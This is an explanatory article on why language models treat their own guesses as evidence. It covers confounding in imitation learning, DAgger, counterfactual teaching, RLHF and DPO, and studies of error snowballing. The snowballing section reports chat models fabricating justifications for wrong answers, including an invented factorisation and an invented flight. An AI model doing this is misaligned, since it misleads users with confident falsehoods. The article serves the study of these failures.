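Ortega and colleagues show three runs of twenty rounds for each method. They labelled the best arm as 1, and each digit below is the arm the learner pulled in that round.

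| | Conditioning | Intervening |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 34333 33333 33333 33333 | 14431 11531 11411 11111 |
| Run 2 | 21212 11111 11111 11111 | 54534 53323 11155 11111 |
| Run 3 | 55222 25241 22222 22225 | 21115 45414 51111 14111 |

Over three runs, the learner that conditions settles on arm 3, then arm 1, then arm 2, so it finds the best arm only once. In the first run it pulls arm 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds, although only five rounds pay. The learner that intervenes tries more arms and ends up mostly on arm 1 in every run. *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (Ortega and Braun, 2008) shows that an agent that intervenes converges to the right behaviour under fairly mild conditions. One is that any hypotheses the agent cannot tell apart must call for the same actions.

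The three runs illustrate the effect but are too few to measure it, and some are more repetitive than the stated rules suggest. Even a learner certain about arm 3 should copy the expert's carelessness and pull that arm only 60% of the time. The chance of 18 such pulls in a row is about 1 in 10,000, so the printed runs may come from slightly different settings.

The rules themselves imply that a learner can get stuck. Suppose arm 1 is the best, but a learner that conditions on its own choices is nearly certain that arm 3 is. In an average round, its choices add about 0.90 to the natural logarithm of the odds of arm 3 against arm 1, and the payouts subtract only about 0.38, so the learner grows more certain of the wrong arm the longer it plays. If the best arm paid 90% of the time and the others 10%, the payouts would subtract about 1.23 and the learner would eventually recover. The two effects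 would cancel if the best arm paid about 86% of the time and the others 14%.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, found such tipping points in simulations. They ran five-armed bandits for 2,000 rounds, varying the expert's error rate and the noise in the feedback, with 100 trials at each setting. The learner that intervened matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information. The learner that conditioned matched the expert at some settings and failed completely at others, and a slight change in either parameter could move it from success to failure. When it failed, it kept repeating its first random choice and was right one time in five.

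Conditioning worked over a wider range of feedback noise when the expert was more careless. This fits the calculation above, because a careless expert's choice is weaker evidence about the best arm, so the learner draws a weaker false conclusion from its own choices. Swamy and colleagues call the repetition "latching". They link it to earlier reports that self-driving systems trained on human driving tended to repeat their last steering, braking or acceleration command.

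### When the error disappears

If the context already reveals the hidden information, conditioning and intervening give the same answer. A player who can see the prize through the side of the box learns nothing more about its location from anyone's choice, including their own. In chat, once a user pastes in the paper's title page, the question of who wrote it no longer has a latent confounder. Ortega and colleagues expect the error to be negligible in many practical settings because the observations often reveal enough about the task.

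When the context reveals only part of the information, a single unlucky token can still badly mislead the model. In the invented example, suppose the conversation makes one author 97% likely and each of the others 1%. If the model names the likely author, conditioning on that name raises the author's probability only to 99.9%. But sampling will sometimes produce one of the unlikely names, and conditioning on it then raises that author's probability from 1% to about 37%.

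The error also disappears if the people who wrote the training text had no more information than the model has. Suppose everyone who wrote about the paper had guessed its author at random. Then P(a | θ) would be the same for every θ and would cancel out of the formula. The model would have learned that such names provide no evidence, so its own guess would not affect its later predictions.

### Why more data and larger models don't remove it

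In the prize-or-frog game, the model already predicts the expert's games as well as anyone could without knowing where the prize is. More records of the same kind would confirm that a prize always follows the expert's choice. Douglas and colleagues conclude that a larger model trained on more of the same data would still make the error, because the error comes from the structure of the data and not from a failure to predict them.

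Pretraining penalises the uncertainty a model should keep after its own guess. In the example with four possible authors, suppose a human text names one of them and later reveals the truth. A model that assigns 95% probability to the named author has an average loss of 0.25 when the text reveals the answer, compared with 1.39 for a model that stays at 25% for each author. Gradient descent therefore pushes the model towards relying on the name, which is correct for human text.

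A developer also can't fix the problem by looking for better-matched records in the dataset. If the expert in a record opened box 1 and the learner draws box 2, the record does not show what would have happened next. Another record may begin with box 2, but it comes from a game in which the prize was in a different place. Ortega and colleagues stress that even a dataset with every possible sequence of choices and results would have this defect. To get the right answer from recorded demonstrations, the developer has to add assumptions about what the expert knew, and Ortega and colleagues describe how to do this as an open problem.

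Scale helps indirectly. A larger model trained on more text may have learned who wrote the paper and so not need to guess. The error should therefore be possible on fewer questions as models learn more facts. But some of what shapes human writing, such as private experiences and unstated intentions, never reaches the training data, and a model of any size has to guess about it.

Adding the model's own uncorrected text to the training data would not help either. Ortega and colleagues warn that a model which trains on a web full of its own output will only confirm its existing biases. The underlying difficulty is that an ordinary network receives the same token whether it or someone else wrote it. They suggest using two different symbols, x for a token the model observes and do(x) for one it writes. For three words with two possible values each, this raises the number of distinct histories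 from 8 to 64, and the training would have to cover both versions of each word. Chat formats do mark which turns belong to the assistant, so a chat model has the information it needs to tell the two apart, but pretraining on human text does not train it to use that information this way.

### Exposure bias

Researchers had long known of another way a model's own output can cause errors. A model trained only on contexts written by people has not been trained to continue from its own mistakes. This mismatch between training and use is called exposure bias, and the same problem appears in robotics when a machine learns by imitating an expert. A program trained only on good driving has seen few examples of a car near the edge of the road, so one small steering error can put it in a situation where it makes larger ones.

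*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard bound. A learner that errs with probability ε in the situations an expert encounters can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps on its own. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and 100 steps, the expected number of mistakes along the expert's path is 0.1, while the bound for the learner on its own is 10. In one sequence-prediction problem that the paper cites, the expected number with the same values is about 4.7.

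Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. The learner trains on a set of expert demonstrations.
2. It then acts on its own, and the program records the situations it gets into.
3. The expert supplies the right action for each of those situations.
4. The program adds these examples to the dataset and trains the learner again on all of them.

Repeating steps 2 to 4 fills the dataset with situations the learner's own behaviour produces. If the expert can recover quickly from a mistake, the expected number of mistakes then grows in proportion to T instead of T². Ross and colleagues used the method to train programs that steered a car in the racing game Super Tux Kart and played Super Mario Bros.

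Exposure bias and the auto-suggestive error both begin when a model generates its own context, but perfect imitation would eliminate only exposure bias, because T²ε is zero when ε is zero. The model in the prize-or-frog game already predicts the expert's recorded choices and their results perfectly, yet it still expects a prize from a box it chose at random. The context "box 1" is also familiar to the model, since half of the training records contain that choice. Only the reason for the choice has changed, and the context doesn't show that reason.

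Ortega and colleagues compare their training scheme, counterfactual teaching, with DAgger. Both ask an expert for the right action in situations the learner has reached by itself. DAgger does so because those situations may be unlike the training data, and its advantage over ordinary imitation shrinks as the learner gets better at predicting the expert. Counterfactual teaching deals with a latent confounder, which is information that affects the expert's actions but is hidden from the learner. In that case, the learner needs the expert's corrections no matter how expressive the model is or how much data it has, and the expert must be able to see the hidden information.

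Swamy and colleagues draw the boundary less sharply, treating missing information as one cause of the shift in inputs that DAgger was designed to handle. A learner that can't see what the expert sees will make early mistakes, which lead to situations the demonstrations never covered. This is compatible with the prize-or-frog argument as long as "perfect imitation" means predicting the expert as well as the visible record allows. The learner can't copy every choice of an expert who knows more, at least at the start.

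Swamy and colleagues also tested the idea on simulated robots that had to run at a target speed. In one task the expert knew the target, while the learner could see only whether it was running too fast or too slow. A record of the last five time steps gives the learner more information for working out the target. But a learner trained only on demonstrations performed worse on average with this record, as it would if it were treating its own past actions as the expert's. The same record caused no such sharp decline in a learner trained with DAgger.

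## Can fine-tuning on human feedback remove this error in principle?

Fine-tuning can remove the auto-suggestive error if the model trains on text it wrote itself and the training signal depends on what is true. SFT on human replies does not meet the first condition, and RLHF meets the second only as far as its raters know the truth. Ortega and colleagues designed a training scheme called counterfactual teaching that meets both, which provides a standard for judging the stages of chat training.

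### Counterfactual teaching

The scheme needs a collection of tasks and an expert who is available throughout training. For each task, the program draws the hidden information θ and shows it to the expert but not to the model. Each of the model's turns then has four steps:

1. The model assigns a probability to every action the expert might take next.
2. It samples an action from those probabilities. This action enters the context and takes effect in the task.
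3. The expert, who knows θ and has seen the same history, shows what they would have done instead.
4. The program computes the loss −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the expert's action. It then discards the expert's action and continues from the model's.

The teaching is counterfactual because the expert's action never takes effect. The model also trains to predict how the task responds to its own action, which Ortega and colleagues call factual teaching.

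No gradient passes through the sampled action. Otherwise the program could reduce later losses by steering the model towards actions whose consequences are easy to predict, instead of by improving the predictions.

In a recorded demonstration, θ influenced every earlier action in the context. Here, the model chose those actions without knowing θ. Across all training runs with the same visible history, θ therefore follows the distribution p(θ | do(a), o), where a stands for the model's past actions and o for the responses. The loss is lowest when the model matches the experts' average choice over those runs:

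P(next action | a, o) = Σ_θ p(θ | do(a), o) · P(expert's next action | θ, a, o)

Ortega and colleagues prove this for a model flexible enough to represent the solution.

In the earlier example with four possible authors, if the model has just named Maxwell in 1,000 training conversations, Maxwell wrote the paper in about 250 of them. An informed expert would carry on in those and correct the name in the other 750. The model learns that its guess is right 25% of the time, instead of the 95% it would infer from human text.

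The model would not necessarily learn to say "I don't know", though. The expert always knows the author, so a model that imitates the expert's corrections will replace one guess with another. To learn to admit ignorance, it would need an expert who writes what someone with the model's knowledge should say.

### What recordings lack, and what can replace the expert

Recorded demonstrations can supply this signal only for the model's first action. If the model then departs from the record, the record doesn't show what the expert would do next. Another record can't show this either, for the same reason as in the prize-or-frog game.

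Some methods add the missing assumptions or replace the expert. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) lets the learner explore with its own policy and uses the results to train a separate model that infers the hidden variable. In theory, this recovers the expert's policy without querying the expert. The paper also proposes a theoretical method that uses only recordings.

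Swamy and colleagues note that counterfactual teaching is equivalent to FORWARD, an imitation-learning algorithm from 2010, with this loss. They prove that a learner trained on its own behaviour can match the expert's average performance over a long enough task, with or without an expert to consult. The proof requires that the history eventually reveals the hidden information and that the expert can recover from a mistake with a limited drop in performance. The guarantee is weaker for a learner trained on recordings because it includes the sum of all early errors.

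If a conversation about an obscure paper never reveals who wrote it, no training method could make the model match an informed expert in that conversation. Removing the auto-suggestive error would only keep the model from becoming more confident in its guess.

### Retraining on real outcomes

Douglas and colleagues show that real outcomes can take the expert's place. Their example is a trader who always knows whether a stock is about to rise or fall. A model that sees only the trades and the profits learns that every trade makes money. Write o for what the trader knew, π(a|o) for the trader's choices and τ(s|a,o) for the probability of outcome s. The model learns

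P(s | a) = Σₒ τ(s|a,o) · P(o) · π(a|o) / P(a)

The model then makes its own trades, and the developer retrains it on those trades and what came of them. Its choices are independent of o, so the last factor disappears:

P(s | a) = Σₒ τ(s|a,o) · P(o)

If rises and falls are equally likely, the predicted chance of a profit drops from 1 to ½. The developer never needs to see o, but o must vary independently of the model's choice, and the outcome must be real. The result is therefore compatible with Ortega's warning about models that train on their own text, since a web page full of a model's guesses doesn't record which ones were right.

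Douglas and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated padlock with 15 two-way switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game and the other five had random settings. The expert players knew the whole code and needed at most 15 moves. A small network trained on their games could learn the ten fixed settings, but it also learned that a lock opens once an expert has finished moving the switches.

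The team then let the network play, relabelled unsuccessful games as failures, and trained it on the results. They measured delusion as the KL divergence between the network's probability that the lock has opened and the true probability.

| | Delusion measure | Locks opened |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on expert games | 1.386 | 16.3% |
| Then trained on its own games | 0.177 | 17.1% |
| Trained only on random games | not given | 0.05% |

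The first value is ln 4, the divergence for a network that assigns success a probability of 1 when the true probability is 1/4. After retraining, the network had mostly stopped predicting successes that hadn't happened.

However, the network hardly got better at opening locks. Douglas and colleagues expected a network that had seen failures to try more combinations. A player who sets the ten known switches correctly and then flips each of the others once tries 6 of the 32 possible combinations and opens 18.75% of locks. Both versions scored a little below that. The unrounded percentages fit whole numbers of games out of 10,240, and with that many games, chance alone could plausibly produce the difference.

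The experiment is very different from chat. A padlock opens or stays shut after every move, whereas a false statement about a paper usually has no visible result. The hidden information was five random switches, and the formal analysis covers only simple cases with one hidden step. Douglas and colleagues leave full-scale language models for later work.

### Predictor-policy incoherence

In the same paper, Douglas and colleagues describe a related error, predictor-policy incoherence, in which the model chooses its next action as though a less competent player would choose its later actions.

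A simple game illustrates the error. A player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and every other sequence loses. If the training data comes from players who choose at random, a diamond start wins only a quarter of the time, because most players who start with a diamond choose a heart later.

The developer can prompt the model for a winning player's moves by placing a "win" token at the start of the record. Two thirds of the winners in the data began with a heart, so the model begins with a heart two thirds of the time, even though it would always have completed the three diamonds itself. Retraining the model on its own winning games gradually changes this. The retraining rows below follow from the paper's rule.

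| | Starts with a diamond | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | 50% | 37.5% |
| Model asked to win | 33% | 67% |
| After one retraining | 50% | 75% |
| After two | 67% | 83% |
| After three | 80% | 90% |

Douglas and colleagues prove that such retraining converges to an optimal policy. For a game with a single move, the probability of action a after k rounds is proportional to

π₀(a) · P(win | a)ᵏ

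where π₀ is the original policy. An action that wins twice as often as another thus doubles its relative odds each round. The theorem assumes a finite game that ends in a win or a loss, a player who sees the full state, and an original policy that gives every action some probability. It also assumes that the model learns each new policy exactly, and it promises the optimum only after infinitely many rounds.

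The player in the theorem sees the full state, so the theorem doesn't apply to the auto-suggestive error, which comes from hidden information. The trader argument covers that case.

In a tic-tac-toe experiment, a model that moved first and was asked to win scored 0.71 against a random opponent, with a draw counting as half a win. Two rounds of retraining raised this score to 0.83. Measured incoherence fell from 4.48 to 4.05 after the first round, then rose to 4.63 after the second. This is consistent with the theory, which predicts a decline only in the limit.

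A chat model might similarly avoid a difficult proof method because most people who try it get it wrong. Training on its own attempts could teach the model how well it does with that method.

### Written replies and filtered samples

Ortega and colleagues don't assess SFT, preference pairs or reward models, so how well each stage meets their conditions has to be inferred.

SFT on human replies keeps the confounder. Someone who writes an example reply about a paper probably knows or looks up who wrote it, and the rest of the reply depends on the same knowledge. SFT therefore again trains the model to treat a name in an assistant's reply as reliable. If a stronger model wrote the reply, the name is evidence to the extent that the stronger model had learned the answer. If the stronger model guessed the name and then elaborated on it, SFT trains the student to do the same.

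Training on the model's own successful answers doesn't necessarily help either. Suppose a model plays the prize-or-frog game itself and the developer keeps only the games it wins. In every remaining record, the chosen box contains a prize, just as in the expert's records, so the filter has restored the link between the choice and the hidden information. In the padlock experiment, Douglas and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the failures and labelling them.

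Some recent methods for training agents (models that use tools over many turns) come closer to counterfactual teaching. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) adapts the DAgger algorithm to such agents. A student and a teacher model take turns, or the student acts first and the teacher finishes. The student then trains on the teacher's choices in contexts that the student partly generated.

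In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) let a student model start repairing a software bug, then switched to a stronger model at a random turn. They kept only runs whose repair passed the tests, and they masked the student's part, leaving it in the context but excluding it from the loss. Counterfactual teaching likewise never uses the model's own action as a training target.

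The share of bugs that a 32-billion-parameter student fixed on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, rose from 31.2% to 40.0% with masking, but only to 31.8% without it. Masking made no difference for a seven-billion-parameter student on a different test set.

Lauffer and colleagues designed the method to address exposure bias and did not test for confounding. Their expert knows more about programming than the student, but it sees the same transcript and has no private information about the bug. Filtering for successful repairs may also restore some of the link that the student's own actions would have broken.

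A teacher model can also be wrong. *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) objects that DAgger relies entirely on its teacher, and proposes a method that filters out the teacher's errors. Counterfactual teaching has the same weakness if its "expert" only guesses better than the model it teaches.

### Stored preference pairs

Preference pairs can teach a model what to do after its own mistake, but only if they contain such mistakes. Suppose two replies both begin by wrongly naming Maxwell as the author. One then describes his career, and the other admits that the name was a guess. A rater who knows who the author is prefers the admission.

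DPO would work well on this pair because the shared opening contributes equally to both sides of the loss and cancels out, so the update affects only what follows the wrong name.

Most pairs probably don't have this form, because two replies sampled separately tend to diverge early. If the preferred reply names the right author and the rejected one names Maxwell, DPO makes the right name and the details that follow it more likely, and Maxwell and his biography less likely. But it doesn't show the model what to write if it names Maxwell anyway. Selection is also a problem, because raters chose the preferred replies partly for being right, so the names in them are once again good evidence.

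The correction is even weaker if other models wrote both replies, as they did for many of the pairs used to train Olmo 3. The training data may then rarely show how the model's own mistakes begin.

### Reinforcement learning and what the grader knows

Reinforcement learning on the model's own replies removes the link between the words and the hidden information, because the model generated those words without that information. Whether this corrects the error depends on the reward.

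Suppose the model names one of the four possible authors and then either elaborates or admits that it was guessing. An informed grader gives 1 point for elaborating on the right name, 0 for elaborating on a wrong one and 0.5 for the admission. Elaborating averages 0.25 points because 25% of the guesses are right, so training favours the admission. This holds even if the model assigns its guess a probability of 95%, because the average reward depends on how often the guesses are right.

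Now suppose the grader recognises only some of the wrong names and gives the rest full marks. If it catches a fraction q of them, elaborating earns

0.25 + 0.75 × (1 − q)

This is more than 0.5 unless the grader catches over two thirds of the wrong names. If the grader catches fewer, training rewards the model for sticking to its guess. A reward model that has learned to give higher scores to fluent, consistent replies would have the same effect, so RLHF with an uninformed grader could make the error worse.

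The KL penalty also holds on to earlier habits. In the exact solution to the RLHF objective, the odds between two continuations are the SFT model's odds multiplied by exp(Δr/β), where Δr is the difference in reward. If the SFT model elaborates 95% of the time, the informed grader's advantage of 0.25 for the admission has these effects:

| β | Elaborates after training |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 61% |
| 0.05 | 11% |

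In RL with verifiable rewards, an answer key determines whether the model's answer is correct. A model that corrects a wrong step and reaches the right answer gets the full reward, so it can learn to correct its own earlier work. But answer keys exist only for certain kinds of problems, and they usually check only the final answer. If every token gets the same credit, as in Olmo 3, training rewards the wrong step along with the correction.

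Douglas and colleagues suggest that RLHF already reduces both errors they describe, because it trains models on their own outputs. They did not test RLHF or DPO, and they leave the effect of these methods on predictor-policy incoherence to future research.

### Role tags as markers of authorship

A model that has learned not to treat its own guesses as evidence should still learn from what the user says. Since nobody knows in advance whether the user or the model will write a given token, Ortega and colleagues conclude that the model must train on each token both as the user's and as its own.

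In principle, the role tags in a chat template could make the same distinction as the separate symbols x and do(x). The network would treat "Maxwell" after a user tag as evidence and "Maxwell" after an assistant tag as its own choice. This extends the idea of Ortega and colleagues, who don't discuss chat templates.

The assistant tag has no such meaning until training gives it one. During SFT, the text after the tag comes from an informed writer or another model, so the network learns that assistant turns are especially reliable. Reinforcement learning could teach it the opposite where the facts are uncertain, because the tag then precedes the model's own guesses and the reward depends on whether they are right.

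A role tag also identifies a speaker in the conversation, who may not have written the words. Some interfaces let a developer write the beginning of the assistant's reply. When Lauffer and colleagues switched from a student model to an expert model mid-task, their software rewrote the student's earlier steps in the expert's format without indicating that another model had taken them. A model that relied on the tags would have wrongly treated those steps as its own.

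### Esanu's argument that the confounder remains

In *Scrutinizing the foundations* (2024), the philosopher Andreea Esanu doubts that human feedback can remove the error. She considers models trained only by self-supervision, such as BERT and GPT-3, the most prone to it. Human feedback helps in part by reducing exposure bias, but neither fine-tuning with people in the loop nor RLHF explicitly addresses the confounding, so ChatGPT would still be at risk.

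Her argument is strongest for questions that the feedback doesn't cover. A rating shows which reply someone preferred, but not what that person knew or why they preferred it. On a new question, the model may go back to relying on stated names, a habit it learned from human text. Fewer errors on the rated prompts would not show that this habit was gone.

This argument is convincing against SFT and against RLHF with uninformed graders, but it doesn't show that the confounder must remain in every kind of feedback training. When a model writes its own replies and the reward depends on the truth, the hidden information no longer influences the words in the context, even if the developers never thought about confounding. How far the correction extends to new questions has to be tested empirically.

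Esanu illustrates the error with a reading list in which ChatGPT attributed Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* to Ludwig Wittgenstein. She suggests that the model had run out of authors it associated with the topic and attached a new title to a name already on the list. But the title contains Wittgenstein's name, so a simple wrong association would explain the mistake just as well.

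She also argues that a recurrent network might suit the problem better than a transformer. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and carries a summary forward, while a transformer, the design behind most chat models, can use the whole context at each step. She thinks counterfactual teaching assumes a recurrent network.

The scheme that Ortega and colleagues propose needs a model with memory, and they name transformers as one option. A model that receives the entire history needs no separate memory, and a shortened history can work well if it is long enough. The padlock experiment used a transformer, and its delusion measure fell about eightfold. A recurrent network trained on human text would also learn the misleading link between a name and the truth.

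Esanu likens counterfactual teaching to teacher forcing, the usual name for training on contexts taken from the data, as in pretraining and SFT. Both penalise the model for giving the expert's choice a low probability. But after a model has guessed "Maxwell", counterfactual teaching leaves "Maxwell" in the context and asks the expert what should come next. Teacher forcing puts the real author's name there instead, and so preserves the conditions that produce the error.

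## How far do deployed chat models still build on their own mistakes?

Chat models that answer without reasoning first still make more mistakes once they have made some, and making the model larger doesn't seem to help. Models trained to reason before answering often recover from a small mistake, but they can follow a long stretch of wrong reasoning to the end. Nearly all the evidence comes from open models, because researchers usually test recovery by writing a mistake into a model's reply and letting it continue, which many commercial systems don't allow.

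### Snowballing in ChatGPT and GPT-4

The effect was easy to produce in early chat models. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three sets of 500 yes/no questions. The first set asked whether a number was prime, the second whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and the third whether a list of 12 flights connected two cities. The correct answer was always yes in the first set and no in the other two. ChatGPT answered 40% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 only 17%.

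Both models nearly always answered "yes" or "no" before any working, then made up a reason. Asked whether 10,733 is prime, GPT-4 answered no and said that it equals 3 × 3,577, which is actually 10,731. In a new session, GPT-4 correctly answered that 10,733 is not divisible by 3.

Zhang and colleagues showed the models their own false claims in separate sessions. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%. The researchers use the term "hallucination snowballing" for cases where a model commits to a wrong answer and then makes further errors that it would otherwise avoid. The correct reply to these checks was no, so a tendency to answer no may have raised both percentages. The models may have memorised some of the claims they didn't reject, which would be a different problem from snowballing.

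The prime number example fits the account of the auto-suggestive error well. A person who writes that 10,733 isn't prime has usually found a factor first. GPT-4 answered "no" without finding one, then continued as though a factor existed. The latent confounder is the calculation a human author would have done beforehand.

But simpler explanations, which don't require the model to infer anything about an author, fit too. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models learn in training to continue a text consistently. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) describes snowballing as association, in which repeated wrong answers strengthen the link between the words in the context and the false continuation.

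The models avoided many of these errors when they reasoned before answering. With the added line "Let's think step by step", they made no mistakes on the senator questions, and their error rates were at most 10% on the prime number questions and 30% on the flight questions. But about 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a snowballed claim. In one case, ChatGPT miscounted the flights out of a city and then invented a flight to match its count.

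### A running total over 100 turns

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested longer conversations with a task that requires almost no outside knowledge. The prompt gives the model a list of common words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the user sends one word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total. If "alarm" is worth 88, "coach" −31 and "doubt" −64, the right replies are 88, 57 and −7.

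The researchers tested Alibaba's Qwen3 models (4 to 32 billion parameters) and Google's Gemma 3 models (4 to 27 billion), requiring them to answer directly, without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest model in each family got the first turn right almost every time.

If a model had a constant accuracy p per turn, its chance of completing t turns without a mistake would be pᵗ. At 99% accuracy, that chance would drop to 50% after 69 turns. The best model, Qwen3 32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns.

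Accuracy per turn also declined as the conversation went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number correctly to its previous total, so an early mistake didn't automatically make later turns count as wrong.

To find the cause of the decline, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with a fully correct history, accuracy was lower than at the start, so a long context does some harm by itself. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. The histories had the same number of turns, so length cannot explain this additional decline, which the researchers call self-conditioning.

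Larger models stayed accurate over more turns but were no better at withstanding errors in their history. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues conclude that scale does not reduce self-conditioning, and at one point say that scale increases it. Part of that increase could reflect the larger models' higher starting accuracy, which leaves more room for a drop.

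### Does reasoning remove the effect?

By contrast, Qwen3 models with reasoning mode switched on kept about the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to solve the task rather than continue the text. The software also deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, which may have made each turn more independent of the last. The reasoning the models wrote never referred back to their earlier answers.

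Gemma 3 12B performed considerably better, without any new training, when it was given only the most recent turns of the conversation. Gemma 3 models that wrote out their reasoning in every turn still performed worse when the history contained errors. But their earlier reasoning stayed in the context, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning either.

Telling the models to check their earlier work helped less. The Gemma 3 models improved at first, but the checks filled the context and accuracy later collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

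Models that reason can carry out very long calculations within a single reply. Sinha and colleagues measured how many numbers a model could add in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 could add 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, while DeepSeek-V3 without reasoning managed only a few. If GPT-5 never corrected itself, it would have to get only about 1 in 10,000 additions wrong to achieve this. A model this reliable has few mistakes to build on, but the result doesn't show how it would respond to one.

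### Believing the total or imitating the errors

In its simplest form, the auto-suggestive error would make a model treat its previous total as correct. This would carry a mistake forward, but it would not lower accuracy per turn as Sinha and colleagues measured it, because they counted a correct addition to a wrong total as correct. Something else must make the next addition less reliable.

Their explanation is that the model imitates the text so far, and the most likely continuation of a record full of wrong answers is another wrong answer. The same tendency helps when a prompt contains good examples.

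Ortega's distinction between conditioning and intervening also applies to imitation if the hidden information is how careful the author was. Suppose 90% of authors make a mistake in 1% of their answers, and the other 10% make one in 30% of theirs. Before seeing any answers, a reader should put the probability of a mistake at 3.9%. After one mistake, the probability that the author is careless rises from 10% to 77%, and the probability of a mistake in the next answer rises to 23%.

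Expecting more errors after seeing one is sound reasoning when someone else wrote the text. But a model that drew the wrong answer at random has learned nothing about any author, so its predicted error rate should stay at 3.9%. If it imitated its own errors, it would then be making an auto-suggestive error, which is a mistake about who is writing rather than about what is true.

The correct histories separate the effect of errors from the effect of length, but they don't show whether it matters whose errors they are. The researchers wrote the wrong answers themselves and presented them as the assistant's. One could test this by presenting the same answers as another speaker's. If accuracy fell just as much, the model would be responding to errors in general.

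A test for the error about facts would have to vary what a human author could have known. The running total is a poor test because the prompt contains everything needed to calculate the right answer. The questions about primes are closer to such a test, since a human author would have done work that the model skipped.

### Planting a single slip

Other studies alter the reasoning within one reply. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, had each model write the first 100 tokens of a solution. A second model, Llama 3.1 405B, then inserted an error, such as moving a decimal point or swapping multiplication for division. The first model continued from the altered text as if it had written all of it.

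They repeated the test with openings written by another model. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K arithmetic problems that each model solved, for six of their seven models. QwQ and R1 are reasoning models, and the other four are ordinary chat models.

| Model | No planted error | Error in its own text | Error in another model's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 | 8.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8 | 12.1 | 16.3 |
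| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 46.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1 | 41.8 | 39.0 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2 | 66.4 | 24.0 |
| R1 (671B) | 96.4 | 89.3 | 87.0 |

R1 recovered almost completely from errors. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, its score dropped only from 91.9% to 90.0%. QwQ did better after an error in its own text than ordinary models twice its size, but its advantage was smaller on MATH-500, where it scored 61.6% compared with 54.0% for Qwen 2.5 72B.

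Most of the models did about equally well with their own text and another model's. This fits Ortega and colleagues' assumption that the network processes both in the same way. QwQ is the exception, and Silver and colleagues think it starts checking its work only when the opening resembles its usual style.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning training, because the models differ in size and origin. The planted errors may also have been easier to spot than natural ones, since they came from another model and weren't text the tested model was likely to produce.

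### Harder problems and longer detours

Recovery also depends on how difficult the problem is for the model. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) took solutions that had led to a right answer, altered one step and deleted everything after it. It then measured how often the model followed the altered step to a wrong answer.

| Followed the error | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | R1-Distill 7B |
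|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school arithmetic | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| MMLU, exam questions | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| BIG-Bench Hard, difficult reasoning | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

On a set of harder arithmetic problems, Gemma followed 64.5% of the altered numbers, about 16 times its rate on GSM8K. A model that can work out the answer from the question has little need for the steps it has written, but on a hard problem it relies on those steps, whether they are right or wrong.

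The figures for BIG-Bench Hard are probably too high. In a random sample, human readers found that Gemma had followed the error in 24% of cases, while the automatic labels gave 44%. The human readers' rate was still higher than the rates they found on MMLU (15%) and GSM8K (zero).

Gemma's low rate on GSM8K seems to contradict the previous experiment, in which the larger Gemma 2 27B solved only 12% of the problems after a planted error. Jia and Mu used only problems the model had already solved and placed many of the errors later in the solution, where they found errors did less harm. Because the two studies differ so much, comparing models within one study is safer than comparing them across both.

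R1-Distill 7B followed far fewer planted errors than Llama. Jia and Mu credit reinforcement learning, but that took place in R1, and DeepSeek made the 7B model by training a small Qwen model on text R1 wrote. The errors were also planted in the solution the model writes after its reasoning, and the reasoning may already have contained the right answer.

Models have much more trouble recovering from longer stretches of unhelpful reasoning. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) inserted whole passages into the reasoning of R1-Distill models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The passages solved the question wrongly, solved a slightly different question, or dealt with an unrelated one. In the worst case, accuracy fell by 92% of its original value.

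When asked to classify these passages, the models were good at recognising most of them as unhelpful. The larger ones identified irrelevant passages almost perfectly, yet they continued from the same passages when these appeared in their own reasoning. They were much worse at identifying wrong solutions to the right question, so their failure to recover from those is less surprising.

Given only the first tenth of an irrelevant passage, the smallest R1-Distill model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest. Larger models also did no better than smaller ones in the s1.1 family, which learned to reason by fine-tuning, or in the EXAONE Deep family, which had reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will abandon a bad start.

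Yang and colleagues read 30 failures of the 70B model. In 28 of them, it continued the irrelevant line of thought. It stopped to reconsider at least once in 29 of the 30, but it checked details of the wrong problem instead of returning to the user's question.

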